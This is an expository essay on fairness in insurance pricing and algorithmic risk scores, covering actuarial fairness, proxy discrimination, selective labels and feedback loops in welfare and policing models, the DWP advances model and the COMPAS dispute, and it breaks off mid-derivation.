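The best argument for actuarial fairness is that other customers pay for every discount. If an insurer charges careful and reckless drivers the same, the careful drivers pay for the reckless drivers' accidents, and they may well be poorer. Prices that follow risk also give people a reason to reduce it. *Understanding Insurance*, a law article on limits to insurers' discrimination, gives this as one reason for letting insurers sort customers. An insurer that ignores a real difference in risk may also lose its low-risk customers to a competitor that doesn't.

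Solidarity's best argument starts from what insurance is for. People buy it to share the cost of bad luck, and being born with a high risk is bad luck too. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, set out a formula that shows what is at stake. Let Y be a person's claims and Θ everything about the person that affects them. The total variation in claims then splits into two parts:

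Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

Insurance claims vary partly because some kinds of people have higher expected costs than others, and partly because of luck among people with the same risk profile. Under a perfectly fair actuarial price, customers pay for all the differences in expected cost through their premiums, and the insurer pools only the luck. Each new characteristic used in pricing moves some of the variation from the pool to the customer. An insurer that could predict everything would charge each person the exact amount of their future claims, so there would be no reason to buy insurance.

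No insurer comes close to knowing Θ, so in practice every price is an average over some class of people. A price based on age alone is right on average for each age, and a price based on age and race is right on average for each combination of the two, so both are calibrated. Actuarial fairness rules out prices that get the averages wrong, but it doesn't determine which classes to average over, a difficulty its defenders tend to overlook. The Kansas insurance regulator ran into the same problem in 1909 with a rule that insurers must treat similar people alike, because the rule didn't specify what makes two people similar.

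One popular test for whether insurers may use a characteristic is whether people can control it. On this view, smokers may be charged more for life insurance because they could stop, but nobody should pay more because of their genes. It is difficult, though, to separate what people can control from what they can't. Barry and Charpentier give the example of people who live on a flood plain, some because they like the view and others because they can't afford to live anywhere else.

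Solidarity might also lead insurers to sell less cover. *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance* compares American states with strong and weak laws against racial discrimination by life insurers. Coverage is about three percentage points lower in the strong-law states, but the study attributes this more to stricter regulation in general than to the discrimination laws. Black people's likelihood of buying a policy, relative to white people's, is the same in both groups of states.

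### The sex cases

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women the same monthly pension. Because women live longer on average and so collect more payments, the department required its 2,000 female employees to contribute 14.84 per cent more than comparable men. In *Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans sex discrimination in pay.

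Both sides accepted that women live longer than men on average. The court reasoned that the Act protects individuals, and many women die before the average man does. Such a woman would have taken home less pay all her working life and received nothing in return. The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The court's answer is probably the best short statement of the case for solidarity. It said that in any group scheme "the better risks always subsidize the poorer risks", as unmarried workers do when the scheme pays pensions to widows, and that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another.

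Because there were five men for every woman in this case, the subsidy cost each man less than it saved each woman. If everyone had the same salary and the fund needed the same total, a single rate would be about 2.5 per cent above what the men had been paying and about 11 per cent below what the women had been paying.

Taken alone, the argument about individuals would stop insurers from using any class at all, because every actuarial class, including every age group, contains people who don't fit it. The ruling is limited by the Act's list of protected characteristics, the traits on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Congress had put sex on that list beside race, and the court observed that nobody would read the Act as allowing separate pension contributions by race, although the mortality figures would support them.

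The court also said that an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market. Arizona had a similar plan. Its employees paid in equal amounts, and private companies chosen by the state turned the savings into a monthly income, which was lower for women. The companies' tables used age and sex but not smoking, weight or medical history. Arizona argued that the two pensions were worth the same because a woman could expect more payments. In *Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court replied that they are worth the same only if one predicts her lifespan from her sex, which the law forbids. The state was responsible for the companies' tables because it had chosen the companies.

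Neither ruling helped people who had already lost money. The *Manhart* court refused refunds because pension managers could reasonably have thought the practice lawful, and *Norris* covered only contributions made after the decision. Both rulings apply only to employers, so an insurer could still base the price on sex when an American bought the same pension privately.

The European Union went further. A 2004 directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women, but according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, it let member states keep exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged the exception, and the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in 2011 on narrower grounds than *Manhart*. The court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable for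 insurance purposes, so an exception with no end date worked against the directive's aim. The ban took effect on 21 December 2012. *Unisex Insurance Pricing*, by Schmeiser and colleagues, explains that it covers new contracts.

The ban's effect on premiums is easier to forecast than to measure. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) describes estimates from seven EU countries, including Belgium and the Netherlands, which already had unisex car insurance. Oxera had earlier forecast that young women in Britain would pay about a quarter more to insure a car. The actual effect is less clear because Britain also changed its law on injury claims in April 2013, a few months after the ban, and that moved car premiums too. The economist Stephen McDonald avoided some of this problem by comparing British quotes for people in different jobs. He found that after the ban, prices for young drivers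 in mostly male occupations rose relative to prices for those in mostly female ones, so prices still partly reflected sex even though insurers had stopped asking about it.

### Why deleting a characteristic does not remove it

An occupation that predicts sex is a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for another. Some American lenders and insurers deliberately used neighbourhoods to avoid Black customers, but a pricing model will also use proxies that nobody intended if they improve its predictions.

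In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 drivers, group A has 400 drivers with sports cars and 100 with family cars, while group B has 100 with sports cars and 400 with family cars. Within each group, a driver with a sports car costs £100 a year more in claims than one with a family car. Among drivers with the same type of car, one in group A costs £200 a year more than one in group B.

Let Y be the claims, X the type of car and D the group. The best-estimate price uses everything: E[Y | X, D]. The second price simply omits the group. It is E[Y | X], the average cost of everyone with that car:

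E[Y | X] = sum over groups d of E[Y | X, d] × P(d | X)

Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed a third price in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2022). It averages the same group prices but weights each group by its share of the whole population, P(d), whatever the car. For a sports car, the second price is 0.8 × £500 + 0.2 × £300 = £460, because four in five sports car drivers belong to group A. The third is 0.5 × £500 + 0.5 × £300 = £400, because each group makes up half the population.

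| Driver | Number | Best-estimate price | Group omitted | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sports car | 400 | £500 | £460 | £400 |
| A, family car | 100 | £400 | £240 | £300 |
| B, sports car | 100 | £300 | £460 | £400 |
| B, family car | 400 | £200 | £240 | £300 |
| Average for A | 500 | £480 | £416 | £380 |
| Average for B | 500 | £220 | £284 | £320 |

A sports car adds £100 to a driver's expected cost, but it adds £220 to the price once the insurer removes group membership from its pricing. The extra £120 is the £200 difference between the groups, multiplied by the difference in group A's share between the two kinds of car (0.8 − 0.2). Drivers from group B with sports cars are overcharged the most, paying £160 more than the best estimate of their cost. The closer the link between car and group, the less the removal achieves. If everyone in A drove a sports car and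 everyone in B a family car, removing group membership would leave every price unchanged. A model with hundreds of inputs can come close to this result even if no single input reveals much about a driver's group.

The discrimination-free price brings the sports car's effect back to £100. The two groups still pay different amounts on average, £380 and £320, because they drive different cars. The method allows this difference, but whether it is legitimate depends on the characteristic behind it. Few people would object to insurers using sports cars, but many would object to them using neighbourhood.

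The method requires the insurer to know everyone's group, at least in the data it uses to build the model, even though the aim is not to use it. Many insurers have no records of race. The prices may also fail to cover the claims. If a sports car driver in group A cost £600 instead of £500, claims would average £390 per driver and the discrimination-free premiums only £375, so the insurer would have to raise every price by 4 per cent. Most of group B also pay more than they would if the insurer merely omitted the group. The 400 B drivers with family cars pay £300 instead of £240. If group B were women, a rule meant to stop sex discrimination would raise prices for most of them.

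Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, used data from a car insurer to compare prices that simply omitted sex with a benchmark that prevented the other characteristics from acting as proxies for it. They found that proxy effects were likely for young and old drivers. A regulator could make the same comparison for other traits, provided someone had recorded them.

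### Credit-based insurance scores

American insurers have used credit records to set car and home premiums since the 1990s. A credit-based insurance score uses the same kind of data as an ordinary credit score, such as late payments and outstanding debts, but is designed to predict insurance claims. It contains no information on race, but Black and Hispanic Americans have lower scores on average, so it may act as a proxy for race.

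The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tested whether credit-based insurance scores stand in for race and ethnicity in a 2007 report on car insurance. It found that the scores predict claims, including within each racial group. Adding the score to the model raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10 per cent and of Hispanic customers by 4.2 per cent. When the commission also included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, so that the score could no longer stand in for them, the increases were 8.9 and 3.5 per cent. About a ninth of the increase for Black customers therefore came from the score standing in for these characteristics, and the rest came from the score's own relationship to risk.

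If that is right, a discrimination-free price would hardly help, because the method removes only proxy effects and this one is small. Most of the gap would remain because Black customers have lower scores and people of any race with lower scores claim more. The commission also tried and failed to build a score that predicted as well but had smaller racial gaps. Critics, including one of its commissioners, objected that the data came from insurers who had volunteered it and had an interest in the result.

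The argument has since moved to why the scores work. Barry and Charpentier describe a study by Barbara Kiviat (2019) of the hearings that state regulators and legislators held on the question. Insurers said that people who are careful with money are careful drivers. Their opponents answered that the scores predict who files a claim after an accident, not who has an accident. People with savings can pay for a dented door themselves and keep a clean record, but people without savings have to claim. Either explanation is good enough for an insurer, which pays only when someone claims. Kiviat found that policymakers cared a great deal about which explanation was true, because they were unwilling to make people pay more for being poor.

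*Pricing Protection*, a working paper by Joshua Blonz, Mallick Hossain and Joakim Weill, found that American homeowners with poor credit pay 24 per cent more for the same home insurance than those with high credit scores. It also used a natural experiment in Washington state, where the insurance commissioner banned the use of credit scores in 2021 and a court ruled the following year that he had no power to do so. The link between credit and price weakened considerably under the ban. Removing a characteristic can evidently reduce its effect on prices when the remaining inputs are poor substitutes for it.

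The United States still has no national rule on which personal characteristics insurers may use. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar the use of credit history in pricing car insurance, most states allow it, and Colorado requires insurers to test their models for racial effects. *Race and Insurance*, from the state regulators' association (NAIC), separates classifications "grounded in legitimate risk assessment" from those "rooted in bias". Prudential's 1881 terms for Black customers would fit the first category, since Black customers did die younger. Credit scores fit it too, and the states disagree about whether that is enough to justify using them.

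## Training data from past decisions, and feedback loops

A life insurer learns how long nearly all its customers lived, because their families file claims. A benefits agency learns about rule-breaking only among the people it investigates, usually because someone already had a reason to investigate them. The agency's outcome data are called selective labels, and a score trained on them reflects whatever guided the earlier decisions to investigate. Once officials use the score to choose whom to investigate next, it also affects its own future training data.

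### What Rotterdam could not learn from its records

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, but it had accidentally included it in the source code of some charts it sent.

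The model uses 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, languages and caseworkers' remarks about things such as appearance. It consists of 500 decision trees, each of which applies up to nine tests, such as whether the person is a woman, to arrive at a number. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. The score is the total of these numbers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The city's rule was to investigate the highest-scoring tenth, though on average it selected about 1,000 people a year this way. Some had a home visit, in which investigators reportedly counted the toothbrushes, while others only had to show bank statements.

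The city's evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. Random checks had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 per cent of recipients. If that is the right baseline, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged had breached the rules, and the other 68 were investigated without having done so. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model's accuracy curve "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh if the city's figure is right. But random selection is easy to beat, and *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods.

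The training labels came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. About half of the people investigated had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample. That alone would only make the scores too high, and the ranking could still be right. The bigger problem is that the training set included too few young people. People under 27 were about 7 per cent of recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. If 30 per cent of those 52 had broken a rule, the margin of error on that figure would be about plus or minus 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 880 people. Age was nonetheless by far the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

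More data would not have helped if investigators chose different groups in different ways. Some of the training cases came from anonymous tips and some from "theme" investigations of, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but investigators find a breach in 60 per cent of cases that start with a tip and 30 per cent of theme cases. If four in five of the women in the data came from tips and four in five of the men from theme investigations, the recorded rates would be 54 per cent for women and 36 per cent for men, and the model would learn that women are riskier. Nobody knows whether this happened in Rotterdam, since the journalists never got the labels.

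Rotterdam defended its model on the grounds that it did not detect fraud and only estimated risk from historical benefit data, according to an account relayed to the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021). But historical data contain little information about kinds of people whom nobody checked. Suppose an agency has checked 100 people out of a group of 1,000 and found that 50 had broken a rule. The group's true rate is 5 per cent if none of the other 900 broke a rule and 95 per cent if all of them did, and the agency's records are consistent with any rate in between.

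Narrowing that range requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two to get a single answer. The first is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome is equally common in those checked and those not checked. A good tip violates this, because the neighbour who sends it knows something that isn't in the file. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of person has some chance of being checked and some chance of not being checked. A fixed cutoff violates this, because a score below it gives a person no chance of being checked.

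Bail has the same problem in reverse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a judge's decision leaves a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime. Those are the outcomes that bail scores predict. A court therefore never finds out that someone it detained was safe, just as a welfare agency never finds out that someone it left alone was breaking the rules. In both cases the data leave out the mistakes that would show the score was wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a lender or employer accepts only people with one characteristic and all of them turn out well. Every new observation then confirms the rule, however well the rejected people would have done.

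### The data loop

Rotterdam retrained its model every year on data that included the results of the model's own referrals, as well as those of random and theme checks. This created a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data or behaviour that its later decisions depend on. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the simplest case of such a loop. The paper is about police patrols, but the same arithmetic applies to welfare checks.

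Imagine an urn with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, which stand for the recorded breaches in groups A and B. To decide whom to check, an official draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. If the check finds a breach, the official adds a ball of that colour. Suppose the two groups are in fact equally risky. The next ball added is then red with probability 0.6, so the expected share of red balls is:

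0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies at every step, so on average the share stays at 60 per cent, even though an accurate record would move towards 50. Individual runs drift, and with this starting record about 19 in 20 settle between 50 and 70 per cent. Chance affects the result more when the starting record is smaller. With 6 red balls and 4 black at the start, group B ends up with the larger share about one time in four.

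Proportional checking has a fairly mild effect. The result is much worse when an agency sends every check to the group with the larger record. The table assumes 100 checks a round, each with a 20 per cent chance of finding a breach. It shows the average records of groups A and B, with A's share in brackets.

| Round | Checks in proportion to the record | Every check to the larger record |
|---|---|---|
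| Start | 60 : 40 (60%) | 60 : 40 (60%) |
| 1 | 72 : 48 (60%) | 80 : 40 (67%) |
| 10 | 180 : 120 (60%) | 260 : 40 (87%) |
| 100 | 1,260 : 840 (60%) | 2,060 : 40 (98%) |

A cutoff like Rotterdam's works more like the right-hand column, because people ranked below it get no checks from the model at all.

Ensign and colleagues' best-known result concerns two areas that differ slightly in risk. If checks find something 10 per cent of the time in one area and 11 per cent in the other, proportional checking eventually sends every check to the second area, although its right share is about 52 per cent. This is very slow. If the safer area starts with 60 per cent of checks, then, ignoring luck, it takes about 65,000 checks in total for the riskier area to draw level, or 65 years for an agency doing 1,000 a year. Reaching a 90 per cent share would take over 100 trillion recorded findings. When differences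 in risk are small, the realistic danger of proportional checking is that an early mistake never goes away.

The feedback loop develops faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when old records fade faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They let old records fade by 1 per cent a day, which kept the totals small enough for new findings to matter. The urn model eventually sent all the police to the first area, when the right share was 56.7 per cent. They also ran PredPol, a commercial policing program, through 300 simulated years. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right share.

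Data from outside the loop help a great deal. If residents' reports count for half of the record and match the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60 per cent of the police, which is still wrong, but not by much. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reports are less reliable than this.

The evidence for the data loop comes mostly from models. The Oakland crimes were simulated, and *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also used simulated crimes, in Baltimore, where police start out fairly evenly spread and become concentrated within about a year. The nearest thing to a field test is a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler in 2018, which found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between patrols guided by the algorithm and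 patrols guided by human analysts. But the trial targeted burglary and car crime, which victims often report, so it is a weak test of what would happen with drug arrests. The loop certainly existed in Rotterdam, but its size is unknown because Lighthouse Reports could test only the final version of the model.

### Harcourt's ratchet and the economists' case

Bernard Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* (2007) argues that profiling can fail even when the profile is accurate. Gross summarises two arguments from it. One is the "ratchet": if police concentrate on a group that offends more, that group's share of arrests will exceed its share of offenders, and the arrest figures will then seem to justify still more attention. The other concerns elasticity, meaning how much people change their offending when the chance of a search changes. Both appear in this invented example, in which police move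 1,000 searches from group B to group A:

| | Equal chance of a search | More searches of A |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of A (10,000 people) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Searches of B (40,000 people) | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Offenders in A | 1,000 | 950 |
| Offenders in B | 3,200 | 3,400 |
| Offenders caught | 420 | 445 |
| All offenders | 4,200 | 4,350 |

The police catch more people, and their hit rate rises from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The ratchet is the gap between group A's share of those caught, now 43 per cent, and its share of offenders, which is only 22 per cent. There are also 150 more offenders, because more members of B offended once they noticed that the police were paying them less attention, while members of A hardly changed their behaviour.

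The economists whom Harcourt was answering judge police searches by their hit rates. If searches of a minority succeed less often than searches of white people, they infer bigotry. If the rates are equal, they conclude that police are simply searching where they are most likely to find something. They think police should keep shifting searches towards the group that offends more until deterrence makes the hit rates equal. In the example, A's rate is still higher (9.5 against 8.5 per cent), so they would recommend moving more searches to A.

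That advice reduces crime only if A responds strongly enough. Harcourt suggests that it may not, because poorer people have fewer other ways to earn money. This is plausible, but the economists can fairly reply that he is guessing how strongly A responds, and that profiling would reduce crime with other numbers in the table. The response is hard to measure because nobody sees the offences that police miss. The ratchet occurs whatever the elasticities are. Arrest data from profiled searches overstate the difference between the groups, and anyone who trains a score on them should correct for that.

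### Decisions that change the person

The data loop changes the records without changing the people they describe. A decision can also change the outcome that the score predicted. A defendant held before trial because of a high score may lose a job or a home and become more likely to offend, which would make the score look right.

This loop is easier to measure than the data loop, because courts often assign bail judges more or less at random and some judges detain far more people than others. Comparing defendants assigned to strict and lenient judges shows the effects of detention. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang made this comparison for Philadelphia and Miami in 2018. Detention made people more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and less likely to have formal work afterwards. It had no net effect on future crime, because detained people committed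 fewer offences while they were locked up, which roughly offset the increase after their cases ended.

In 2017, Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson found a worse result for people charged with minor offences in Harris County, Texas. Those detained were 25 per cent more likely to plead guilty than similar people who were released, and over the next eighteen months they faced about 30 per cent more new felony charges. This comparison depends more on statistical controls, so some of the gap may reflect differences the court records missed. Still, one would expect detention to do the most harm, relative to the crime it prevents, when the people detained are minor offenders.

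The two studies found different effects of detention on later crime, but both found that it increases convictions. That is enough to create a feedback loop, because most risk scores count past convictions. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail will have a higher score at the next arrest, even if detention had no effect on their behaviour.

The most famous and most disputed example comes from mortgage lending. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government agency that refinanced mortgages, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities for lending risk. It coloured the lowest-graded areas red, which gave "redlining" its name, and most Black city residents lived in those areas. Another agency, the Federal Housing Administration, insured new mortgages. Wiggins finds that race was a factor in the underwriting manual it used for those decisions. If lenders avoided an area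 because of its grade, owners there couldn't sell or repair their houses, and the area would decline as predicted.

Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder tested this in 2021 by comparing neighbourhoods on either side of the map boundaries. They found that a lower grade led to less home ownership, lower house values and more segregation in later decades. They found broadly similar results when they compared cities just above and just below the population at which the agency drew a map. But Price Fishback and colleagues found in 2022 that the Federal Housing Administration had refused to insure mortgages in poor urban neighbourhoods before the maps existed, and hardly changed where it insured them afterwards. The agency that drew the maps had lent widely in those neighbourhoods, including to Black owners.

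Fishback's evidence makes the maps a less likely cause of the decline, but it doesn't rule out redlining. A government insurer that turned down the same areas from the start could have caused the same damage without using the maps, and its refusals may explain some of the differences at the boundaries. Withholding credit probably harmed these neighbourhoods, but it is still unclear how much of the harm came from the maps.

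### Prices that drive customers away

Insurance has a loop in which the customers choose. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, 25 each with expected claims of £200, £400, £600 and £800 a year. It cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, £500. Each customer knows their own risk and will pay up to 10 per cent more than their expected claims. Leaving out the insurer's costs, this happens:

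| Year | Price | Customers offered it | Who leaves | Average claims of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £500 | 100 | Those expecting £200 or £400 | £700 |
| 2 | £700 | 50 | Those expecting £600 | £800 |
| 3 | £800 | 25 | Nobody | £800 |

Each price was the correct average for the people the insurer offered it to, but the first two were too low for the people who accepted. Economists call this adverse selection, and they call its extreme form a death spiral. How far the process goes depends on how much people value cover. If customers would pay 20 per cent above their expected claims, those expecting £600 would accept the £700 price, and the process would stop with half the customers still insured.

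Researchers have seen death spirals in real insurance markets, though less often than the theory might suggest. David Cutler and Sarah Reber documented one at Harvard, which in the mid-1990s began contributing the same amount to whichever health plan an employee chose. Healthier employees left the most generous plan, its premium rose, and within three years the plan was gone. New York state seemed at risk of the same thing in 1993, when it required insurers to charge small firms one price regardless of age or health. Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo compared New York with Pennsylvania and Connecticut and found no death spiral, although many people moved to cheaper, more restrictive plans.

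Insurers usually remedy this by scoring customers more finely, so that the £200 customer gets a £200 price. The alternative is to stop people leaving, for instance by making cover compulsory, which protects the pool without sorting anyone.

### Weighting and random checks

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple repair for the data loop. If police go to an area 90 per cent of the time, the system should discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there. Equivalently, it can keep every incident but divide its count by the probability of the check that found it, a method survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. In the 60:40 example, 100 checks find 12 breaches in group A and 8 in group B. Dividing by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 20 each, so the record moves towards equality, with group A's share at 52 per cent after ten rounds and 50.2 per cent after a hundred. The repair also worked on PredPol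 without changing the program, though the results stayed noisy.

Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of being checked works only if the agency knows that chance, and nobody can calculate it for a check prompted by a neighbour's tip. The chance must also be above zero, because if the agency never checks a group, it has no cases from that group to weight. When the chance is very small, a single case can distort the whole estimate. A breach found in someone with a one in a thousand chance of being checked counts as a thousand breaches.

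Random checks solve both problems, because they give everyone a known chance of being checked. They also miss fairly few breaches that the model would have found. If Rotterdam had given 100 of its 1,000 yearly model referrals to people chosen at random, it would have found about 10 fewer breaches a year at the rates above. The city did run random checks, but it mixed the results into the same training set as those from tips and theme investigations, which made them much less useful. The French family benefits agency avoided this by training its current model only on random checks. Harcourt would go further and replace profiling with random sampling altogether. That would end the ratchet, but an agency with a reasonably accurate score would then have to investigate more innocent people for each breach it found.

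### The British advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Fraudsters exploited this, and by the end of 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had identified 97,780 suspected cases. Since May 2022 it has used a machine-learning model to pick out risky requests before paying them, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. An official then reviews each flagged request and approves or declines it.

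The model's designers considered the problem of selective labels. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a published fairness assessment, explains that officials also receive a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk. Officials aren't shown the risk rating or told that a referral came from the model. Someone who knows that a computer has flagged a case may look harder and find more, and the extra findings would then count in the model's favour. The low-risk cases also help DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses. The burden on honest claimants looks modest. Flagged requests that officials went on to approve had a median delay of one day, which is much less intrusive than the home visits in Rotterdam.

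DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a comparison sample. The assessment describes that sample as low-risk and high-risk advances combined "in equal proportions". If this means half of each, the figure cannot be a simple ratio. Let h be the share of high-risk requests that officials find fraudulent and l the share of low-risk ones. The sample's fraud rate is then (h + l)/2, and the ratio is:

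h ÷ (h + l)/2 = 2h/(h + l)

This can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if the low-risk requests contain no fraud at all.

There are innocent ways to get 2.9. DWP may have weighted the two halves back to their true shares of all requests. Or "equal proportions" may mean the same fraction of each kind, say 1 per cent of the high-risk requests and 1 per cent of the low-risk ones, which would make the sample representative without weights. Either way, if the model flags a share q of requests, the ratio becomes:

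h ÷ (qh + (1 − q)l)

A result of 2.9 is then possible if the model flags no more than about 34 per cent of requests. DWP may instead have compared the high-risk requests with the low-risk half alone. That would be misleading, because the ratio against the sample it describes would be only about 1.5.

Neither the assessment nor the official transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states the weighting. The record describes the sample only as "stratified random" and withholds the scale of the model's use. The National Audit Office repeated the figure as "around three times". DWP has since written to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee under a heading about the model's "effectiveness assessment" (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 10 July 2026).

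Even a properly weighted 2.9 does not measure how much of the fraud the model catches. That share is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags, so a model that flags 1 per cent of requests would catch about 3 per cent of the fraud, and one that flags 10 per cent would catch 29 per cent. The absolute numbers are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, put the total at around 7,000 rejected requests and less than £5 million saved over three years. By comparison, DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

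Schofield also told the committee that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme for advances and so cannot measure exactly what proportion of requests are fraudulent. This is odd, because a correctly weighted control sample would give an estimate of that proportion. Perhaps the sample is too small for official statistics, or DWP does not treat an official's refusal as proof of fraud. If the second is true, the 2.9 figure is a comparison of refusals rather than frauds.

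IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing another model, which would pick existing Universal Credit claims for review. Outsiders could check the claimed improvement for either model if DWP published how many requests or claims the model scored, how many it flagged, and how many in each half of the control sample were reviewed and found fraudulent.

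## The COMPAS dispute and why fairness measures conflict

Outsiders had the kind of counts for COMPAS, a risk score used in Broward County, Florida, that DWP has not published, and they still reached opposite conclusions about whether the score was fair. Northpointe sold COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Most people booked into the county jail answered a questionnaire, and the software gave them scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new offence, a violent offence and a missed court date. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race was not an input, and the formula was secret. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial.

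### ProPublica's figures and the replies

In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and looked up their criminal records to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. For the error rates they used 7,214 people and treated every score above 4 as high risk. These are the counts for the two largest groups:

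| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Hit rate | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is the share of rearrested people whom the score had not flagged. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

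Northpointe, now called equivant, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It based its defence on the hit rates. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to be rearrested, and that likelihood was about 60 per cent for either race.

Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended the score on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that 29 per cent of white and 35 per cent of Black defendants with low scores were rearrested, compared with 53 and 56 per cent for medium scores and 73 and 75 per cent for high ones. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Adding race did not significantly improve the prediction once they knew a person's score, age and sex. They also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scale on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe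 had built it for people already sentenced to supervision. That objection seems fair, but it applies mainly to Broward County, which was using the scale that way.

Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's cutoff, which groups medium scores with high ones. But their own tables also show the gap, with false positive rates of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants. When they flagged only scores of 8 and above, the rates fell to 14 and 5 per cent, but the ratio between them grew.

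ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly claims that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. By ProPublica's own counts, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores were rearrested, against 63 per cent of Black defendants with higher scores. ProPublica had misread the likelihood ratio, which is the share of rearrested people whom the score flags as higher risk, divided by the share of other people whom it flags. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. It measures how much a flag raises the odds of rearrest, not the resulting odds. White defendants start at odds of 0.65 to 1, and a flag raises these to 1.45 to 1, or 59 per cent. Black defendants start at 1.06 to 1, and a flag raises these to 1.70 to 1, or 63 per cent.

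ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same sex, age band, charge level, number of past offences and later recidivism. Age was the strongest predictor in this regression, but ProPublica used only three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. If Black defendants were younger within each band, part of the 45 per cent is an effect of age. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reconstructs parts of the COMPAS formula from public data and disputes some of ProPublica's claims about what it contains.

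### How both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the error rates and the hit rate are tied together by arithmetic. Take N people with base rate p, and let c be the share of rearrested people whom the score catches. It then flags pcN people correctly. Let h be the hit rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − h)/h wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pcN × (1 − h)/h. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

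FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h)/h × c

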